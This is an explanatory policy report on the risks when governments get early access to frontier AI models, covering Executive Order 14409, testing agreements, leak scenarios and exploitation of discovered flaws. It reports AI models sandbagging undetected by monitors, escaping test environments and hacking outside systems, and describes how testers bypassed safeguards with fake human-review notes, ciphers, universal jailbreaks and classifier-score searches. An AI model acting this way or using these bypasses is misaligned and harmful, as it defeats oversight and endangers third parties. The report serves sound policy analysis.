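# Risks created when states get privileged early access to frontier AI models

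## What early government access is and how it is arranged

Early access to a frontier AI model is a government's use or examination of the model before its developer releases it to the public or to other outside users. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that give governments early access are mostly American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Governments usually get this access for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up before release.

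Britain has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the United States signed its first agreements in August 2024. This was fairly quiet technical work until 2026, when models became good enough at breaking into computers that intelligence agencies wanted them too, and President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which models the government should see first. The NSA collects foreign communications and also protects US national security systems, so it has a reason to want software flaws left open and a reason to want them repaired. Much of the worry about early access comes from this conflict.

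### What a government receives

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), that could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. These expose very different things, so this section goes through the possibilities from the least exposing to the most.

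The most limited form of access covers documents and test results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave American and British government testers the design of its safeguards, their known vulnerabilities, internal safeguards reports and its detailed content rules, including the specific requests it prohibits. OpenAI gave the British testers its internal guidance on biological misuse. Someone who stole such documents couldn't run a model from them, but could use a list of known vulnerabilities to get around its safeguards.

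Testers learn more when they can query the model themselves through an interface that the developer runs. The weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on the developer's machines. Anyone who copied them could run the model without the developer. The developer can also cut off access, so an agency has little control over a model it doesn't host. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during an export-control dispute in 2026. Public accounts rarely describe how testers connect, but most government evaluations so far have presumably used an interface of this kind.

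A reduced-safeguard version is a copy of the model with some or all of its refusals removed. Testers want one because a model that declines to write an exploit doesn't show whether it could have written it. The same copy would also be useful to anyone who wanted to misuse the model. This form of access is well documented and apparently routine. The US Commerce Department's testers say that developers "frequently" supply such models. Anthropic gave American and British testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. OpenAI gave the British testers "helpful-only" variants with certain guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections during testing so that the testers could probe each part separately.

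Access to a system's internal workings goes deeper still. OpenAI let the British testers read the chain of thought of its safety monitor models, meaning the text those models write while assessing whether a conversation is dangerous. Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers, the separate programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model. These scores show testers whether each new attempt is closer to getting through, so they can search for a way past the classifiers far more efficiently than by reading refusals. Fine-tuning, or further training of the model on the tester's own data, would also belong at this level, since it would let a government add skills or remove any remaining refusals. Anthropic's fairly detailed list of what it provided does not include fine-tuning.

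Developers are most exposed when a model's weights are placed on government machines. The developer can then no longer see what the government does with the model or switch it off, and its secrets are only as safe as the government's computers. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, and some of that testing may involve weights on government hardware, but no developer or agency has publicly confirmed this for an unreleased model. Kosiba would not say whether any company had supplied an unreleased system. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, comes closest to a confirmed case. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA and Commerce's testing institute both had it that month, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends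 civilian government networks, did not. The terms of that access, and whose computers the model ran on, are not public.

### The agreements with Commerce

The civilian arrangements came first. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that these gave the institute access to new models before and after release, for research, testing and work on reducing risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later noted that the memoranda did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier company.

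In 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name, and its job changed too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the new mandate as built around national security and notes that the British institute made a similar change to its name.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the best public description of how the American civilian arrangement works. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased. Press reports took all 40 to be pre-deployment tests, but NIST's wording could also include assessments after release. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and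 Anthropic to fit its new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements support testing in classified settings. Evaluators "from across government" may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts.

A developer that signs with a standards body in the Commerce Department is also letting in people from other agencies. The announcement does not name those agencies or say what their staff may take back to them. It gives the government's reasons, which go beyond safety and include keeping officials informed about what AI can do and about "the state of international AI competition".

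The deal had industry support. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* includes a statement from Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, calling CAISI the right institution for this work. Within a month, the president had assigned the most sensitive part of the work to someone else.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

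Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws, which made it urgent to decide which government agencies should get the model and when. The government had no settled process for making that decision. *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May over who should do the testing. Drafts of a presidential order suggested that the White House preferred the intelligence agencies.

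The White House withdrew a draft executive order on 21 May after lobbying calls from technology leaders, according to Tech Jack Solutions' compliance newsletter *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026). An earlier plan would have given the government 90 days with each model, but the final order cut this to 30, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Sources disagree on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. Tech Jack Solutions describes it as a mandatory review that the White House then abandoned, while Nextgov/FCW, the better source, described the May plan as voluntary.

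Trump signed the final text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is short, and the part about early access takes up little more than a page.

As a first step, the treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This wording covers only hacking ability, so a model that was alarming for its knowledge of biology, say, would still fall under the CAISI agreements. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see how its model scored.

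The director of the NSA then decides which models qualify. The order tells the director to consult the National Cyber Director (the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Commerce is consulted on the design of the process, through the head of NIST, but the order doesn't mention it in the sentence about who decides which models qualify, even though Commerce housed the only office that had done dozens of evaluations. Developers can't opt out of this step. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The developer's choice comes afterwards, when it decides whether to hand the model over.

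If the developer agrees, the government gets access for up to 30 days. The order makes this access subject to appropriate confidentiality, security, use and nondisclosure requirements, but leaves them for others to write. A developer can also ask whether a model still under development will qualify.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive a covered model after the government and before everyone else. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, which isn't quite right, because public release is a third stage. The order sets no length for the second stage. The word "other" implies that the government is one trusted partner among several, though it is the only one that gets access first.

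The government and the developer choose those partners together. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might receive covered models. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* still called for published criteria and objected that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides who meets it.

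Finally, the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. A standard clause at the end adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. If an agency misuses a model it received under the order, the developer cannot sue under the order and must rely on a contract or another law for any protection.

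The Congressional Research Service found other gaps in the order, which does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on money that agencies already have. The order could also miss dangerous systems if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The order left most of the detail to a "voluntary framework" due by 1 August. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems during testing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified,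 according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, but the administration decided not to publish it.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed at a White House meeting on 4 August, and in particular from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risks". If that is accurate, the framework has departed from the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities, and could cover a much wider range of risks.

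The same sources said that officials from several offices would review the models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. They also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. The full sentence has not been published, and the phrase could refer to government employees or to the company's own. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean the company's employees. In that case the government would be restricting developers' internal use of their own unreleased models, which earlier proposals for regulation had mostly ignored. If the phrase refers to government employees, the limit is a precaution against leaks from the testers.

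Officials also asked companies for versions as close to release as possible. The government then tests roughly what the public will get, but a developer who learns of a serious flaw a few weeks before launch has less room to respond than one who learns of it during training.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside the framework. Axios reported that the text explicitly disclaims any restriction on them once released. No government can supervise a model after many people have copied it, although that is really an argument for examining models before release. The exemption also covers the Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which, as Nolan observed, are among the ones that worry Washington most. It may not be permanent, since officials told companies they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.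 Some open-weight developers are unhappy to be left out because they fear that customers will prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

The argument for secrecy is that the subject is sensitive and the document is still changing. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported a related argument from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who prefers a "flexible, adaptable structure" to formal rules because he thinks rules would be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a fair argument against writing thresholds into statute, but a much weaker one for keeping the current version of an unclassified document private. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made a sensible distinction when he told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation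 for American Innovation, another policy group, filed a freedom-of-information request for the text.

In September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), their letter argued that the secrecy favours the biggest developers, which have seen the framework, over smaller and open-source ones, most of which have not. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It is also unclear whether the programme is running, because Kosiba's remarks in late August did not establish that any company had yet supplied a model through it.

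### Britain and the European Union

The British arrangement resembles the early American one. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models that developers choose to give it. Although it lacks legal power, it has had deep access. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave it the reduced-safeguard models and internal data already described, as well as what the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls non-public tooling and safeguard details.

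The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer can stop providing access. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it had not given UK AISI the model to test beforehand, though similar American bodies had received it. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. This shows that three years of good working relations had not entitled the institute to access, though one missed model does not mean the arrangement has collapsed.

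The European Union, by contrast, has set out its powers in public law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91) and may evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce these powers with fines and restrictions on market access, The Next Web reported that month. RUSI considers the contrast with Washington central: both governments claim the right to examine models, but anyone can read the European conditions, while the American order defines access by a classified threshold and gives the government priority over every other organisation and country.

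The EU's Code of Practice is public, but it asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. RUSI notes that developers are wary of giving the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator and can use what it learns against them. A tester without regulatory powers may well see more than a regulator would, as long as developers are willing to cooperate.

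### The case for early access

The argument for letting governments in early is a good one, and it has become stronger as models have improved.

One reason for early government access is that a developer may miss some of a model's capabilities or be unable to measure them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, can discover unknown security flaws when it has the right tools, and can devise new attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction. It also reports that when testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. If a model can hide its capabilities, several examiners with different methods are better than one. Governments also know things that companies do not, such as how hostile states attack networks, and they can use some of this knowledge only in classified settings.

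Anthropic's account of what government testers have found is decent evidence, though the company has an interest in looking cooperative. The testers found that they could bypass its classifiers entirely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. They also hid forbidden requests in ciphers. They built a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards on many different harmful requests, that was serious enough for Anthropic to restructure its defences rather than fix only that vulnerability. They also automated the search for jailbreaks, using a program to turn a weak one into a strong one. Some of this testing happened before release, when problems are easiest to fix. When a government tester gets access only after release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported of Mythos 5.1, its findings come too late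 for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

Another reason for early access is to give defenders time to patch. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws, so it matters who has it first. A utility with a few weeks' start can repair what the model finds before criminals have the same tool. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, check the reported flaws and get fixes distributed in order of priority, which no single company is well placed to do.

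This argument supports giving defenders a head start, but it gives less support to the month of government-only access that the order adds before other defenders get the model. Anthropic had already been supplying Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing without such a rule. The month makes sense if the government uses it to protect its own networks or to catch a model that should not go to hospitals and banks yet, but otherwise it only delays other defenders' access.

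The last argument for early access is that developers should not be the only judges of their own models. They have large sums at stake in each launch, and incidents in the summer of 2026 showed what they can overlook. An OpenAI agent got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, in an analysis Mitchell cited, counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Meta then disclosed an incident of its own. All of these incidents happened during testing by the developers or their contractors.

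These break-ins happened during testing, so a government review of a nearly finished product would probably have come too late to prevent them. This is a reason to doubt the preference for near-release versions. Independent testing doesn't necessarily require a government, let alone an intelligence agency, because private evaluators can do much of it. But they depend on developers for access and often cannot see classified threat information. Pre-release tests have limits whoever runs them. RUSI points out that many are harmless stand-ins for the real task, and that results change with the software around the model. On balance, the case for having some capable public body examine frontier models before release looks strong, but any particular agency, secrecy rule or order of access needs its own justification.

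### Four ways it can do harm

The simplest danger is a leak. Testers hold models without safeguards and information about how the safeguards work, and they may one day hold the weights too. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such material in federal systems makes those systems a target.

A government can also secretly exploit what testing reveals. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the tester can either tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and use it.

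Early access can turn into intelligence and military use. In a memorandum three days after the order, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The government was therefore acquiring these models for use while it was setting up to examine them.

Early access gives a government leverage over developers who depend on its goodwill and over other countries that must wait to learn whether they will receive a model.

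## How models and secrets can leak through a government tester

A government tester could leak a model's weights, a login to a running model, a version with its safeguards removed, or knowledge gained during testing. The damage varies greatly, because a developer can shut off a stolen login in minutes but can't take back stolen weights.

### What a thief would get

Weights are the worst thing to lose, because a thief who has them skips the work and expense of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, makes this argument, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and engineering, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's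 Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning the structure that the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated costs under half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Once a thief has the weights, they can run the model on their own machines. The developer can't see what they ask it, ban them or restore a safeguard they have removed. It can't recall the weights either, because they are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. By 2024 RAND had identified at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps two, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral. Both leaks came through outsiders who had received the weights legitimately. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were circulating on file-sharing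 networks about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of one of its early-access customers.

A stolen login is a smaller loss because the developer still runs the machines and can block one account or turn off the whole service. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company complied by disabling both for every customer, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). An intelligence agency can also lose access this way, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

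A developer can cut off an intruder's login only after detecting the intrusion, and doing so only stops further use. An intruder who has spent two weeks using a model to find software flaws still knows what those flaws are. With Mythos Preview, an intruder could have found many. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, while the head of the company's red team said that Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands" and also write programs to exploit them.

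Removing the safeguards makes a stolen login much more dangerous but stolen weights only slightly more so. A thief with an ordinary login still has to get past the model's refusals and the developer's classifiers, while one with a tester's login may face neither. A thief who has the weights can usually train the refusals away, so stealing a copy without them only saves some work. Government testers routinely get versions with reduced safeguards, and probably reach most of them through a developer's interface, so their logins are worth more to a thief than a customer's.

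Knowledge is the hardest of these to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's work on weights, covers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can reveal a valuable one in a short conversation or by leaving a screen in view. Testers may learn a good deal of this. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the American framework to face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of adversarial testing. A rival who obtained the answers would still need computing power and data to train a model, but could waste less of both.

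Other kinds of knowledge are useful straight away. A thief who stole a list of unrepaired flaws that a model had found in common software could attack that software until the flaws were fixed, without needing the model. A foreign intelligence service could learn from test results which developer to break into and what it would gain. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relayed an Axios report in December that AI companies had given the NSA that warning. A hostile government would want to know this even if it never saw the models, because it would then have a reason to store encrypted messages now and put its own computing power into the same problem.

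### From the developer to the classified network

The best-documented transfer of frontier model weights to a government machine took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* described a plan to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). Venado is not connected to the wider internet. By August it was on a classified network, where Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) planned to use it for research on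 subjects such as the ageing of plutonium.

OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, so this wasn't early access, but it does show that a leading developer will hand closed weights to the government. The delivery seems to have been about as careful as it could be. Protecting the weights is harder afterwards, when they sit for months or years on a machine that three laboratories use. Los Alamos alone has around 18,000 employees. Most users don't need to copy the weights, and RAND recommends giving them interfaces that let them question a model without reading the underlying files. Security would then depend largely on the much smaller number of people who administer the machine.

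Those people may not work for the government. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported in July that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and the defence contractor Leidos would run an AI cloud for American intelligence and defence agencies inside accredited secure facilities. This adds risk even if both companies are careful, because a contractor brings its own staff, suppliers and maintenance software, and a developer that has vetted the agency may know very little about them.

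Contractors also build the tests, and their recent record is poor. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity testing all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were running without their cyber safeguards and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. No outsider stole a model in any of these cases, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the incidents.

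In August 2026 UK AISI, a government tester, disclosed a similar problem: Mythos 5, again without cyber safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses this together with the company's own incidents and attributes them to a failure of operational security as well as faults in how the models behaved. A tester that can't reliably control what a model does from its test environment shouldn't be too confident that it can keep intruders out.

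Disconnecting a network from the internet prevents a large share of remote attacks. It does less to stop an employee from carrying something out, a supplier from delivering compromised equipment, or information from leaking through ordinary reports and notes sent by less secure routes than the model was. Material can also leak after a 30-day review ends unless the agency deletes its copies, and staff will remember what they learned even if a contract requires them to keep it secret.

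### The Mythos Preview breach

In the closest real case to such a leak, a small group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, though not through a government. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing the same day, with 12 launch partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations that would also receive the model.

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to gather information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg's reporting, says the group combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was hosted. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

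Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had been using the model for two weeks and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the intrusion had gone further, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group had apparently used the model for nothing more harmful than building simple websites. It gained access before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

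The group could use Mythos Preview, but nothing in the reports suggests that it could copy the weights, so Anthropic could end the breach by cutting off the group's access. Less reassuringly, the public learned of the breach because the group chose to show off to a journalist, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet and looked for flaws.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have breached the model. His only evidence was that hobbyists had managed it, so this claim is best read as a guess. He is right that giving more people access makes a leak more likely, although this one came through a contractor rather than a partner company. The case is relevant to governments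 mainly because they also rely on contractors.

### What intelligence agencies have lost

American agencies have lost hacking tools from their own stores several times in the past decade, and one of the losses did enormous damage.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that had come from the NSA. Its most harmful release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, attackers whom the American and British governments later identified as North Korean used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used EternalBlue the following month in NotPetya, an attack that caused more than $10 billion in damage, according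 to a White House assessment. The US government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a large collection of files about the CIA's hacking tools. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing them. Senator Ron Wyden released part of the agency's internal review in 2020. According to the reviewers, staff had shared administrator passwords, and the hacking unit had no effective controls on removable storage. They estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They also acknowledged that the CIA did not learn of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later, and might never have known if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them.

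A more recent loss came through a contractor. In October 2025 the former general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he sold at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker over three years for a promised millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Vetting and network isolation do least to stop people like him, a senior executive whom the company trusted with its most sensitive products.

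These cases can't show how often agencies leak, because outsiders don't know how many secrets the agencies have kept and nobody knows how many thefts have gone unnoticed. The Vault 7 theft may have involved as much as 34 terabytes, yet the CIA missed it for a year. That weakens the argument that copying model weights should be easier to detect because, as RAND observed, frontier models take up terabytes of storage. Stolen weights would also be harder to deal with than EternalBlue, because Microsoft could at least repair the flaw in Windows.

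### How much risk one more holder adds

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 5% chance of leaking a model each year, an agency with a copy has a 2% chance, and the two leaks are independent. The chance that neither leaks it is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, so the chance of at least one leak is 6.9%. Giving the agency a copy would raise the yearly risk of a leak by more than a third.

Now suppose that 40 organisations already have access and that each has a 1% chance of a leak each year. Excluding the developer, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33.1%. Adding the same agency raises it to 34.4%. If the developer is included, the agency raises the chance from 36.4% to 37.7%. The agency is as likely to leak as before, but it adds less risk because the model would have leaked anyway in about a third of years.

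The first outside holder therefore matters most. Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets access before the trusted partners, so it is the first outside holder for up to 30 days. At a yearly risk of 2%, the risk over one month is only about 0.17%, which would be a small risk to accept for a useful examination. But if the agency keeps its copy, the risk continues for as long as the model is worth stealing.

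The sum leaves out how bad each leak would be, so hobbyists who build websites and a hostile state that copies the weights count as one leak each. This matters in the second example because the Glasswing partners apparently had working access to Mythos Preview, and an organisation that never held the weights can't leak them. If an agency holds the weights on its own machines while 40 companies have only logins, the agency is still the first outside holder of the weights. For a leak of the weights, the most serious kind, the relevant increase is therefore from 5% to 6.9%.

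The assumption of independence is also doubtful. One flaw in widely used software, or one contractor who works for both sides, could expose the developer and the agency together. This overlap can lower the chance of at least one leak, which would stay at 5% if the agency leaked only in years when the developer did. The main danger of shared failures is how much they can expose at once. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a leak, the chance that all five leak in the same year is about one in three million. If one agency holds all five models and a single breach would expose everything it has, the chance that all five are exposed in the same year is at least 2%.

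The Congressional Research Service has warned that sensitive material in federal systems would attract attackers, which implies that the agency's 2% risk rises with every model it takes in. If holding many models raised that risk to 6%, the combined risk in the first example would be 10.7%, about double what the developer faced alone.

### Do agencies guard models better than developers?

Defenders of early access can reply that an agency with armed guards and isolated networks is probably safer than a technology company. Developers' own security lapses partly support this reply. The public first learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached meeting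 notes, pay details and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the researchers had not reached model weights or source code, that its monitoring had caught some of the activity, and that it closed the route the same day.

That month, TechSpot reported the arrest of an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room at OpenAI. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the device was meant to record conversations, which is how Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would expect design secrets to leak. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected this to become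 rarer.

The usual yardstick for all this is a scale of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defined each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

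A frontier model that can break into most software is a plausible target for a top-priority operation, so SL5 is the relevant level for the most dangerous models. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, proposed a national effort to reach this very demanding level, which suggests that developers aren't there yet. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They argue that AI data centres need security rules that are written for AI development, can be updated, and don't slow researchers down too much. If they are right, a facility's approval to hold classified documents isn't enough to show that it is fit to hold weights.

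An agency that only wants to test a model can keep it in a sealed room, which gives it an advantage over the developer in protecting the weights. A developer has to keep a commercial model online for its customers, and RAND points out that this limits how far it can isolate the weights. It is less clear that agencies have an advantage in protecting secrets that people know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle, so that few people know any one secret in full, and their two highest levels may require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel. The Commerce Department's agreements make compartmentalisation harder because they let evaluators from across government take part.

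There is also direct evidence that classified networks are vulnerable. American intelligence agencies tested some of their own highly secure systems with Mythos, and an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said at a hearing in June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official, however, said that finding the flaws within hours did not mean that the model could exploit them in that time. The official's narrower account is safer to rely on, and the agencies ran the test to find such flaws. Even so, that account is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is secure once it reaches a classified network.

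A bigger problem with the reply is that the developer keeps its own copy, so an agency's copy adds to the total risk however well the agency guards it. An agency reduces the total only if it makes the developer harder to steal from. The president's memorandum of June 2026 provides for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. On the invented figures above, help that cut the developer's yearly risk from 5% to about 3% would offset the risk added by the agency's copy. The NSA could give most of that help without holding a copy of the model.

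## How governments can secretly exploit what testing reveals

An agency that guards a model perfectly can still misuse what it learns from testing it. When a test reveals a flaw in common software, the NSA's cybersecurity staff have reason to get it fixed, while its signals intelligence staff, who spy on foreign communications, have reason to keep it secret. The agency usually can't satisfy both, because Americans and foreigners mostly use the same phones, routers and operating systems.

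The conflict is sharper when the weakness is in encryption. Encryption works because certain mathematical problems take far too long to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone multiplied together, and a mathematical weakness is a shortcut to the answer. A software maker can often patch a bug in days, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years, and a code-breaking agency that knows a good enough shortcut can read messages in the meantime. If the agency has already recorded the traffic, it can decrypt the messages on its own machines, where the victim can't notice.

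### Head starts

A head start is the time between when a state learns of a weakness and when the public does. During that time, everyone who uses the affected product is exposed without knowing it, except any organisations the government briefs. Those exposed usually include the government's own citizens and its allies. The exposure also outlasts the head start, because people take time to install fixes, and replacing an encryption method doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

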